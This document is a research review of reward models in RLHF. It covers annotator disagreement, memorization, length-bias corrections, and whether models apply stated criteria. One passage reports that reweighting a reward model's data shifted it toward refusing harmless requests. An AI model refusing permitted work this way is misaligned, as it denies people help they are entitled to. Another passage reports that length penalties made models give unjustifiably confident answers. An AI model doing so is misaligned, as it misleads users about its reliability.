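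The persistent part of annotator disagreement (half of Saravanan and colleagues' τ) is the rate at which people disagree with one another minus the rate at which they contradict themselves. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a machine translation study, measured both. People comparing two translations agreed with themselves at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 and with each other at 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If the choices had two options and were evenly split between them, people contradicted themselves about 25% of the time and disagreed with one another about 38% of the time, so roughly a third of the disagreement between people was persistent.

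None of these studies gives a comparable figure for chatbot answers. The 63% agreement rate for Anthropic's helpfulness data implies 37% disagreement. If those annotators had also contradicted themselves 32% of the time, as the ten people did, only 5 of the 37 points would be persistent disagreement. If they had contradicted themselves 11% of the time, the low end for the kidney comparisons, 26 points would be. The people and tasks differ too much for either number to be an estimate, but the range shows how much the result depends on the rate of self-contradiction, which dataset makers rarely measure.

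One person's ratings can also vary. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in PRISM, each pair rated by the same person. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of the pairs. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Someone whose ratings vary like this might still compare answers consistently, because a slider rating also depends on how they use the scale and which other answers are on the screen.

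### Noise, ambiguity or different values

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many recorded preferences are not real preferences. People answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and they often form an opinion from whatever they notice at that moment. The researchers classified 44 cases in PRISM where someone rated identical exchanges clearly differently. They attributed 25 to the absence of any real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to problems such as careless reading, and one to a genuine but unsettled view. Because all 44 cases were selected for inconsistency, the breakdown doesn't show how common such responses are. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgment of the content.

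In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people chose between AI answers and then had to justify their choice, but on some trials the page showed the answer they had rejected. They failed to notice in 91% of 200 trials, and some praised the rejected answer in detail. This is good evidence that people can make up their reasons afterward, but weaker evidence about the choices themselves, because participants no longer saw the two answers side by side and never chose again.

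Forcing annotators to pick a winner makes them appear to disagree more. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of annotators judged 209 pairs of chatbot answers and could call the answers in a pair equal. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In most of the remaining pairs, one group saw a difference and the other didn't. If people who see no difference choose at random when forced to pick, the groups would have given opposite verdicts on at least 17% of pairs. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict on 44% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 10%.

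The opposing view is that disagreement mostly reflects legitimate differences in what people need. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that averaging serves a hypothetical user who resembles nobody. An expert and a novice can want different explanations without either making a mistake. People's stated principles also look fairly stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 PRISM participants the instructions they had written for an ideal AI about 22 months earlier, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. However, Wu's results suggest that people readily endorse what they believe they said before, so showing participants their old answers may have inflated agreement.

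These views conflict less than they seem to, because they are based on different kinds of questions. Repeat studies find the most inconsistency on close comparisons, while the strongest evidence of real differences comes from answers that express contrasting values. An annotator can hold firm religious beliefs without having a fixed opinion about bullet points. A dataset of ordinary requests, where length and format cause much of the disagreement, may therefore contain less persistent disagreement than its contested pairs suggest. A dataset built around controversial topics may contain more.

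Repeating comparisons can't reveal whether consistent annotators interpret the instructions differently. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. To detect this, researchers have to ask annotators how they understood the task or why they chose as they did, as Community Alignment does for some comparisons.

The choice between these explanations affects which data developers keep. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting responses that show no sign of a real preference. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, they found that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, generally toward harmful. The scale may partly explain why more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings, since someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room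 to be inconsistent. They leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model. Filtering could also discard conditional judgments, which look inconsistent when nobody has recorded the situation they depend on.

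## What trained reward models memorize and what they overgeneralize

A reward model can memorize individual minority and conditional judgments without learning the pattern behind them, even if the dataset contains plenty of stable ones. For example, it might score the brief answer higher on every urgent prompt in its training data but favor the detailed answer on a new urgent prompt. Its accuracy on new comparisons would be as poor as if it had never fitted the exceptions.

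*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) separated these possibilities by measuring how much better reward models predict a choice after training on it.

### Comparing models with and without each pair

The researchers started from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and used PRISM (57,900 pairs of answers) and the English part of Community Alignment (137,000 pairs). They drew 25 overlapping subsets from each dataset and trained one reward model on each subset. Every pair was in 20 of its dataset's 25 subsets. Each model trained on either all of a person's choices or none of them.

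For each pair, they calculated two averages:

- T is the probability that the 20 models trained on the pair gave to the person's actual choice.
- G is the probability that the other five models gave to it.

The pair's counterfactual memorization is T − G. Suppose someone chose a one-word answer over a long one. If T is 0.90 and G is 0.25, memorization is 0.65, and the models usually get the pair right only after training on it. If T is 0.95 and G is 0.93, they would have predicted the choice without training on the pair.

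On a plot with T on the horizontal axis and G on the vertical axis, most pairs were near the top right corner, where the models do well whether or not they were trained on the pair. Few were near the bottom right, where the models do well only if they were trained on the pair.

To find out what determines a pair's position, the researchers described every answer with 84 features, such as its length, its emotional tone and whether it complied with the request. They added information from the datasets about the people and the models, then trained a small network to predict T and G. The network explained 56% of the variation in T and 52% in G on PRISM, and 63% and 38% on Community Alignment. The table shows how much each group of features contributed on average, in units that are useful only for comparing the groups.

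| Features | PRISM, T | PRISM, G | Community Alignment, T | Community Alignment, G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strength of the preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| which AI model wrote each answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | one model only | one model only |
| who was choosing | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| compliance, refusal and similar behavior | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

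### Memorizing strong preferences

On pairs they had trained on, the models fitted stronger preferences better. On unseen PRISM pairs, preference strength made little difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation of memory. They think an ideal reward model would use general rules for obvious comparisons and memorize the difficult or controversial ones.

How the models were trained and measured explains part of this result. On PRISM, they were trained with a version of Meta's Llama 2 loss, which increases the required score gap by as much as 1 point for stronger preferences. One extra point raises a predicted probability of 80% to 92%. Meta had already observed that this loss helps when answers are clearly different and hurts when they are similar.

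The Community Alignment models had no such term in their loss, but there the researchers had to estimate preference strength from prompts that several people had judged. When those people disagree, a pooled reward model can at best match the split, so it can't memorize both sides' choices, whatever its capacity.

Memorizing close comparisons would also be less useful than it sounds, because people often change their slight preferences when asked again. There is a stronger case for memorizing difficult pairs when people hold firm but opposite views.

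### Shortcuts that belong to one dataset

PRISM's answers came from 21 AI models, and memorization depended most on which model wrote the answer. The reward models never received the AI models' names, but they could learn each model's style. Their ranking of the 21 models closely matched the human ranking. When a person chose an answer from a usually unpopular model, the reward models predicted that choice poorly unless they had trained on it.

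This shortcut is partly valid, because some AI models write better answers than others. But it is of little use in RLHF, where all the answers to a prompt come from the same language model. In PRISM, the reward models did worse when both answers had the same source, even on pairs they had trained on.

In Community Alignment, one model wrote all the answers, and information about the annotators mattered more. The reward models had particular trouble with unseen choices by annotators with at most a secondary education, who made about 22% of the choices. Almost all of these annotators had joined in a second recruitment wave, added to reach people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these annotators' English or topics, and concluded that the models had memorized a trace of the recruitment wave.

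The data fit another explanation equally well. Education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, so less educated people may have had different preferences. In that case, the models failed to generalize a real minority judgment. Less careful labeling in the second wave could also produce this pattern. Separating these explanations would require more people with little education from the first wave, or repeated choices from both waves.

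### Brief answers, refusals and political topics

Length and compliance influenced predictions about twice as much on unseen pairs as on training pairs. The models had learned that longer, more complex and more compliant answers usually win. They applied this rule to new comparisons and learned exceptions only by training on those specific pairs.

In PRISM, the effect of length was roughly proportional to the difference in length between the two answers. In Community Alignment, the effect was weak, and its direction depended on how length was measured. The evidence on refusals also comes from PRISM, because only about 0.01% of Community Alignment pairs contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal. Even in PRISM the share was only 1.7%, and the models were poor at predicting when people chose outright refusals, both before and after training on those choices. Memorization was clearer when people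 chose answers with disclaimers or comments about being an AI. The models also had to memorize choices of answers in languages other than English.

The researchers then looked for patterns without choosing the features in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks complicated data into a small number of recurring features, on the differences between the two answers' internal representations. GPT-5 described each feature in words, and the researchers kept only descriptions that matched the data. On PRISM, the regions of the map differed clearly:

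| T | G | Typical chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | long, neutral and fully compliant |
| medium to high | low | brief, sometimes a single word |
| medium | medium | opinionated answers on contested political topics |

The models were unsure about the political pairs and stayed fairly unsure after training on them. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest this is because the preferred answer depends on the person's views, which the models aren't given. A prediction near 50% is reasonable for a pooled reward model here, but it means the model has learned neither side's judgments. The researchers call these results tentative and found no comparably clear pattern in Community Alignment.

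### Why this is not simple underfitting

The models often fitted the exceptions in their own training data but failed on new ones, which suggests that they did not lack capacity. The researchers trained 22.5 million added parameters, almost 400 for every PRISM pair, and a few models trained for ten passes appeared to memorize the whole dataset.

The models still underfitted in one sense, because they did not learn when people prefer a brief answer. Comparing training accuracy with test accuracy would suggest overfitting, so a developer might strengthen regularization. That could remove the memorized cases without teaching the model when people want brevity. Memorizing a case can help with new prompts that closely resemble the old one, but not if the model has stored only the wording of a particular answer.

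Further training didn't teach the models the missing rule. Accuracy on new comparisons peaked after one pass through the training data, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment. The researchers continued to three passes to study memorization, and accuracy fell to 63% and 69%. Stopping early would avoid this decline, but the models would probably also fit fewer of the exceptions in the training data.

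Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the analysis with a larger model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama. It memorized slightly more but also did little better on unseen pairs, and the same features mattered. They don't extend this conclusion to models above 10 billion parameters. The Skywork models did improve on hard pairs as their size increased, but they were trained on far more data than Verhoeven's.

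Any single pair's position on the map is uncertain, because only five models estimate G. If their predictions for a pair have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of G is about 0.09. Because the researchers held out whole people, T − G may also include some benefit from training on a person's other choices, although they found that memorization varied more within people than between them. Above all, the results are associations. Brief answers, for example, may be hard to predict partly because people sometimes chose a one-word or empty answer by mistake.

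### What happens when developers correct for length

People sometimes have good reasons to want long answers, which complicates the obvious fix of stopping reward models from favoring them. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which presents one such fix, acknowledges that people often prefer more detail and sometimes explicitly ask for it.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, cite a finding that two common corrections more than double the failure rate on prompts where people favor the longer answer. It comes from an experiment by Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on WebGPT, a dataset of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, and tested three corrections:

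- Balancing the data makes the longer and the shorter answer win equally often for each size of length difference.
- ODIN, an earlier method, splits the score into a length part and a quality part, then discards the length part.
- Bu and colleagues' own method keeps both parts and learns from the prompt how much length should count.

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors when people chose the longer answer | Errors when people chose the shorter answer |
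|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| length part discarded | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| length weighted by prompt | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The error rate more than doubled, from 19.5% to about 45%, on comparisons in which the person had chosen the longer answer. Bu and colleagues labeled these comparisons "length-sensitive" and labeled those in which the person had chosen the shorter answer "length-neutral". They applied the labels regardless of why the person chose that answer, and didn't identify which prompts call for long answers.

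Some increase is unavoidable with this definition, because a model that leans less toward long answers will make more errors where the long answer won and fewer where it lost. If both kinds of comparison counted equally, the error rate would be 41.8% without a correction, 40.8% with balanced data and 42.1% with the length part discarded. The two corrections mostly moved errors from people who chose short answers to people who chose long ones, and overall accuracy fell because the second group was larger. The table implies that the longer answer won about 60% of the time, so always picking it would have been roughly as accurate as using either corrected model.

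Weighting length by prompt lowered the equally weighted error rate to 38.5%, which suggests that the model learned something about when length matters. Its score has the form

r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + w(x) × length(x, y),

where w(x) is the weight that the model gives to length on prompt x. This is an interaction between the prompt and the answer, like the one needed in the urgent-prompt example. The method was more accurate than the other two corrections in all four further tests, which used other datasets or starting models. But it beat the uncorrected model in only one of them.

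Bu and colleagues also trained a language model against each reward model and had GPT-4o compare the answers. The language model trained with balanced data won 25% of comparisons against the uncorrected one and lost 45%, with the rest ties. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, while the uncorrected model's averaged 261. The language model trained with prompt-dependent weighting won 37% and lost 28%, with answers averaging 228 tokens. AI judges often favor long answers, so the first result may partly reflect that bias.

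### When a correction creates another bias

Attempts to correct a bias can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models recognized short and long correct answers equally well. Every model had some length bias, but some favored short answers and others favored long ones. Some efforts to reduce the preference for length had led models to favor concise wrong answers over correct ones.

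A correction for length bias can nearly remove the correlation between score and length across prompts but fail to reduce it among answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that fits a curve relating score to length across all prompts and then subtracts it. Averaged over five reward models, the size of the overall correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But reward models are used to compare answers to the same prompt, and the average size of the correlation among those answers rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. In the smallest Skywork model, with 0.6 billion parameters, this correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23, so shorter answers tended to score higher after the correction. This is probably because the curve also captures differences between prompts, so subtracting it removes too much within each one.

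To correct this problem, *One Bias After Another* proposes removing a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation. This moved the correlation within prompts toward zero in all five models. In four of the five, the answers the corrected model picked won more often than the original's.

Suppressing one bias may also shift a language model toward another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Llama, subtracting a penalty for each token. They ran each setting four times:

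| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 62% |
| accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |
| average confidence the model stated | 80% | 84% |

The researchers' explanation is that a length penalty encourages unjustified confidence because hedging takes up space and reward models favor confident answers. The experiment shows that the penalty caused the changes, since training without it left accuracy and confidence where they had started, but it doesn't establish this mechanism. The researchers didn't test whether stated confidence had more influence on the scores, and confidence rose much less than accuracy fell.

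Length and compliance can be connected in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues describe another team's attempt to improve a 9-billion-parameter reward model by reweighting its training data. Accuracy on one set of safety comparisons fell by 44 percentage points. The team traced the drop to pairs in which a long, compliant answer had beaten a short refusal. Giving those pairs less weight shifted the model toward refusing harmless requests.

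Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't always reveal such side effects, even if the true quality of every answer is known. In their proof, a correction has the same test results with four different starting language models, but training leads to a different outcome for each: a clean improvement, an improvement with a new bias, a harmful new bias, and an overcorrection. The outcomes differ because each language model produces different answers during training. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough measurements of the resulting language model to rule out a new bias.

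Reducing a reward model's biases to human levels is a more promising goal than eliminating them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes reward models fine-tuned on examples that targeted length, jargon and vagueness together. Their measured preference for long answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, compared with 33.7% for people, and their preference for jargon nearly matched the human level. Accuracy on a general benchmark fell by only about 0.9%. But matching people's average preference for length doesn't ensure that a model favors long answers on the prompts where people want them.

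## Whether reward models use a condition when it is stated

A reward model may rank two answers the same way whether or not its input states what the person wanted. Researchers can test for this by changing the stated condition, keeping the answers fixed, and checking whether the ranking changes.

### Splitting the error in two

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, treat each comparison as two tasks: working out the context, meaning the person's situation or aims, and judging the answers within it. Let g(c) be the true score gap between two answers in context c, and m(c) the gap the model predicts in that context. If the true context is c but the model assumes c′, its error satisfies

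|g(c) − m(c′)| ≤ |g(c) − m(c)| + |m(c) − m(c′)|.

The first term on the right is the error the model would make even in the right context, and the second is the error from assuming the wrong context.

Suppose the true gap on urgent prompts is −2, meaning that the brief answer should score 2 points higher. On prompts it takes to be ordinary, each of these models favors detail by 1.4:

| Model | Its gap in the urgent context | Final gap | Error in judging | Error from wrong context |
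|---|---|---|---|---|
| receives the urgency mark and uses it | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| never receives the mark | −1.5 | +1.4 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| receives the mark and ignores it | +1.4 | +1.4 | 3.4 | 0 |

The last two models make the same mistake, but adding the mark to the input would help only the one that lacks it.

Pitis and colleagues conjecture that a more specific context makes the answers easier to judge but is harder to infer. In the extreme case, the context could name the better answer, and inferring that context would be as hard as writing the answer.

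### Preferences that reverse with the criterion

Pitis and colleagues tested the judging step alone with Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a dataset of over 20,000 examples that they generated with GPT-4 Turbo. Each prompt has two answers and two criteria, and a different answer is better under each criterion. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion is the use of nutritional facts and history, and the other is coverage of the effect on the food industry. A model that ignores the criterion ranks the answers the same way in both cases, so it should score about 50%.

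In a second version, a short scenario replaces the criterion. For example, one student is writing the essay for a nutrition class, and another is preparing for a business competition. When people judged 100 examples from each version, they agreed with the intended answer 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

| Model | Neither stated | Criterion stated | Scenario stated |
|---|---|---|---|
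| Llama 3, 8 billion, no instruction training | 51.8% | 67.9% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion | 49.4% | 85.0% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral reward model, 7 billion | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| the same model, fine-tuned on reversals | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

Even without special training, the models used a stated criterion most of the time. They did worse when given a scenario, probably because they first had to infer what the person in it needed. Fine-tuning the Mistral model on RPR, mixed with general preference data, nearly eliminated errors with both criteria and scenarios.

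The test examples came from the same process as the training examples, and Pitis and colleagues acknowledged that their method made the answers fairly easy to tell apart. On another team's dataset, which used system prompts as context, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 67.9% to 78.7%. Shen and colleagues later used RPR to test a mixture of reward models in which a router weights each model according to the context.

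### Asking for bad answers

Pitis and colleagues also tried two criteria that conflict with what reward models usually learn. One asked for nonsensical answers and random ratings, so the scores should have had nothing to do with people's choices. The other asked for examples of poor answers and told the model to rate them highly, which should have reversed the ranking. The table shows how often the models agreed with the original choices of Arena users:

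| Model | No criterion | Nonsense (ideal: 50%) | Poor answers wanted (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, 13 billion | 77.1% | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion | 72.7% | 54.3% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion | 77.8% | 45.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% |
| Mistral reward model, 7 billion | 77.6% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| the same model, fine-tuned on reversals | 77.2% | 53.5% | 51.8% |

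UltraRM, a conventional reward model, barely reacted to either criterion. If the fine-tuned Mistral model had reversed all its rankings, its agreement would have fallen to about 23%. It fell to 51.8%, which implies that the model reversed about 47% of its rankings, assuming reversals were equally common among right and wrong ones. Before fine-tuning, it reversed 23% of them.

This is a harsh test because few users want bad answers. A model might reasonably learn that accuracy matters under every criterion and still respond correctly to a request for brevity. But the results show that a high score on RPR doesn't guarantee that a model will follow a criterion that conflicts with a strong general preference.

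### Personal criteria

Later models can apply explicit criteria almost perfectly in some settings. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,830 questions from different users, covering arts, lifestyle and society. For each question, an existing dataset supplied about five criteria describing what that user needed from the answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and another designed to avoid them.

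The reward models saw the question and the answers, but not the criteria or anything about the user. Ma and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Flash the criteria and the user's history, to estimate the highest achievable accuracy.

| Evaluator | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Llama 3.1), 8 billion | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| InternLM2 reward model, 7 billion | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
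| InternLM2 reward model, 20 billion | 63.2% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with criteria and history | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

Models given no information about the user still did much better than chance. Ma and colleagues explain that personal criteria overlap with general good sense. For example, one user's criteria included communication with a supervisor, which a model can identify as good advice for almost anyone with a problem at work.

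The rejected answers were also somewhat worse in general. Human raters gave them 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen answers. Style may also have helped the reward models pick the right answer. A simple classifier trained on other pairs from the benchmark picked it 61% to 65% of the time using only the frequencies of words like "the" and "of". Ma and colleagues argue that the reward models didn't depend on such cues, because rewording every answer changed the models' average accuracy by at most 2.1 points, but rewording may leave some differences in length and structure.

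The 23-to-25-point gap between Gemini 3 Flash's two results shows how much it gained from having the missing information. It doesn't show that reward models ignore stated conditions, because they never received any. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to a "fundamental inability to accurately infer and apply" personal criteria, but in this comparison the models had only the question to infer them from. The higher result is also inflated, because Gemini had written each pair of answers to meet or avoid the same criteria it then applied, whereas ordinary answers usually meet some of a person's criteria and miss others.

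The reward models became less accurate when Ma and colleagues added up to ten related items from a user's past questions and accounts. They then trained a separate model to turn the question and the user's history into a list of likely criteria. With this list, the reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than with the question alone.

Training reward models to use a description of the user gave mixed results. Across five training methods and three subjects, the description helped an 8-billion-parameter model in 12 of 15 cases but a 3-billion-parameter one in only 5.

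### A list of past choices

A developer can also show a reward model someone's earlier comparisons, labeled to show which answers were chosen and rejected. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use those labels by swapping them, so that the list described a person with the opposite tastes. On average, the swap changed only 14% of the predictions that had been correct. The models had 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, and all the users were simulated.

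The models did make some use of the lists. Adding them raised the smaller model's training accuracy from 48% to 97% on a dataset of users with conflicting priorities, but the model reached only 53% on new comparisons. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before, instead of learning which answers the user liked. Simple changes to the instructions didn't help.

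The proposed remedy uses each past comparison to adjust some of the model's weights before it scores a new answer. The adjustment moves the internal representation of the chosen answer toward higher scores and that of the rejected answer toward lower ones. This raised the smaller model's accuracy on new comparisons from 53% to 75% on the same dataset. On two other datasets, its accuracy rose from 60% to 64% and from 51% to 61%.

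With the new method, 78% of correct predictions changed when the labels were swapped. This is partly by design. In a simplified version of the model, Wang and colleagues prove that swapping the labels exactly reverses the adjustment's effect on the score gap. If the gap is M before the adjustment and the adjustment adds D, swapping the labels changes the result from M + D to M − D. A correct prediction therefore changes only when D is larger than the size of M, so the 78% is the share of correct predictions in which the user's history outweighed the model's general preference. The gain in accuracy on new comparisons is better evidence that the model used the history well.

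Describing a user's past choices in words can also work. Pitis and colleagues simulated five users with different profiles. Their fine-tuned Mistral model predicted 53% of these users' choices with no profile, 80% with the true profile, and 76% with a profile that GPT-4 Turbo inferred from 32 choices. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, a method that trains a model to summarize users' choices in text reached only 51% to 59% accuracy. Those tests used much smaller reward models and different simulated users, so the results don't directly conflict.

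### Training data that doesn't require the prompt

Reward models may ignore conditions because they can predict most training choices without them. *RRM* (2024) argues that a choice can depend on how well an answer suits the prompt or on features unrelated to the prompt, and that standard training can't distinguish the two. Suppose the same answer would win under any prompt in 90% of comparisons, and the winner depends on the prompt in the other 10%. A model that ignores the prompt can still get 95% right if it picks the winner in half of that 10%.

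Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, measured how little one reward model needed the conversation before the answer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's preference data, then removed more and more of the conversation, starting from the beginning:

| Share of the conversation removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
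| 97% | 61.8% |

Part of this is harmless because, as Dou and colleagues found, the information needed to judge an answer tends to come near the end of the conversation, which their procedure removed last. In a few cases, they also edited the conversation so that a good answer no longer suited it, and the answer still got a high score. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only score gaps between answers to the same prompt matter. The edit might have raised a suitable answer's score, or lowered it less than the unsuitable answer's.

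*DARM* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model tends to neglect the context when it is trained on pairs whose quality depends only weakly on that context. Its method adds a term to the training objective that rewards mutual information between the context and the score, given the answer. This measures how much the context helps predict the score once the answer is known, and it is zero if the score depends on the answer alone. In experiments, the resulting models scored answers more accurately than strong baselines on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data, and produced better language models when used for RLHF.

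More mutual information doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses the context better. Adding the same context-dependent amount to every answer's score raises mutual information, but that amount cancels when the model compares two answers. The model still needs comparisons that show how the preferred answer changes with the context. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) splits the score into a part that depends only on the answer and a part that also depends on the prompt, then uses the answer-only part to decide which training comparisons to prioritize.

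### Applying a preference where it doesn't belong

Models can also give a known preference too much weight. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight assistants on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair had the same stored user preference and the same request, but the preference should have guided the answer in only one.

When the assistants chose among four prepared replies, they handled both situations correctly in 24% to 66% of pairs, compared with 12.5% for random choice. Without the description of the situation, five of the assistants favored the preference about equally often in both situations, so their success came from using the description.

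The assistants did much worse when they wrote their own answers than when they chose from prepared replies. Both answers were appropriate in 4% to 18% of pairs, and in 71% to 92% the assistant applied the preference in both situations. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee had just enough credit at a market for coffee from a self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee from the prepared replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

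Some coffee drinkers might agree with that advice, so the intended answer is debatable. However, two people who checked 200 revised pairs almost always agreed on when the preference should apply. The results for written answers also depend on an AI judge, and they exclude answers that offered one option for each situation without choosing between them.

A stricter instruction, with an explanation that a preference can be true without applying, helped only partly. GPT-6 Astra's rate of applying the preference in both situations fell from 71% to 54%. But when seven of the eight assistants chose among prepared replies, the same instruction made them less likely to use the preference where it did apply.

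Lu and colleagues tested assistants, not reward models. Choosing among prepared replies is closer to a reward model's task than writing an answer is, but a direct test would have a reward model score the four replies in both situations. Training with a reward model that overvalued stored preferences could lead an assistant to overuse them, but the experiment didn't test what caused the overuse.

### Capacity, training data or a missing criterion

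Stating the criterion made the largest difference in most of these experiments, and there is some evidence for this in real human choices. Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 to guess a criterion for each Arena comparison from the prompt and the two answers. Adding these guesses raised the fine-tuned Mistral model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When they also gave GPT-4 the person's choice, accuracy rose to 90.9%. A criterion written with knowledge of the choice can reveal that choice, so this overstates the possible gain. But the small improvement from guessing suggests that the prompt and answers often don't show what the person cared about. Developers could ask annotators for their reasons instead.

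Training data also mattered. Fine-tuning cut the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's error rate on RPR from 13.3% to 1.5% with criteria and from 25.1% to 3.8% with scenarios. Since its size didn't change, the model already had enough capacity to use these conditions, but its earlier training hadn't taught it to use them reliably.

Size helped models that hadn't had this training. Llama 3 Instruct did better on RPR with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion, and the difference was much larger when the criterion favored poor answers. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model beat the 70-billion-parameter model on RPR but not when the criterion favored poor answers, so capacity may matter more for unfamiliar conditions. Ma and colleagues found that larger reward models were often no better, but this is weak evidence about whether size helps models use a condition, because their models weren't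 given one.

Fine-tuning on RPR worked under conditions that human preference data rarely offers. The training set contained about 20,000 comparisons, and each reversal appeared alongside its opposite, so neither was rare. Collecting that many comparisons from people at $1.30 each would cost about $26,000, not counting the work of writing the criteria.

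## Experiments with known groups and known objectives

RPR's creators knew which criterion each choice reflected, so they could check whether a model used it. Other researchers have run similar checks by combining choices made for different purposes or by different groups, training a reward model on them without labels for purpose or group, and then testing it on each purpose or group separately.

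### Pooling helpfulness and harmlessness

An early experiment used Anthropic's HH data, in which people judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and honesty and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the objective was easy to infer from the prompts in the original data. Most prompts in the harmlessness part tried to provoke harmful behavior, so a model trained on all the data learned to recognize the type of prompt and apply the matching objective. To keep the prompt from revealing the objective, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective, which left half of the preferences human and half simulated. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

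The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each set of labels, then tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful answer.

| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
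| both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model judged helpfulness almost as well as the helpfulness model did, but it preferred the harmful answer about seven times as often as the harmlessness model did. This happened even though harmlessness determined about half of the labels. Pooling would probably do less damage with the original labels, because the prompts would often reveal the objective.

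### A range of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a distributional reward model, which gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. If someone prefers A to B, the loss is

loss = −log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If A's mean is 1 above B's, the model predicts that A wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 68% when both are 1.5. An answer that splits people about evenly against both much better and much worse alternatives doesn't fit any single score, but it does fit a wide range. A second version divides the probability among ten evenly spaced scores.

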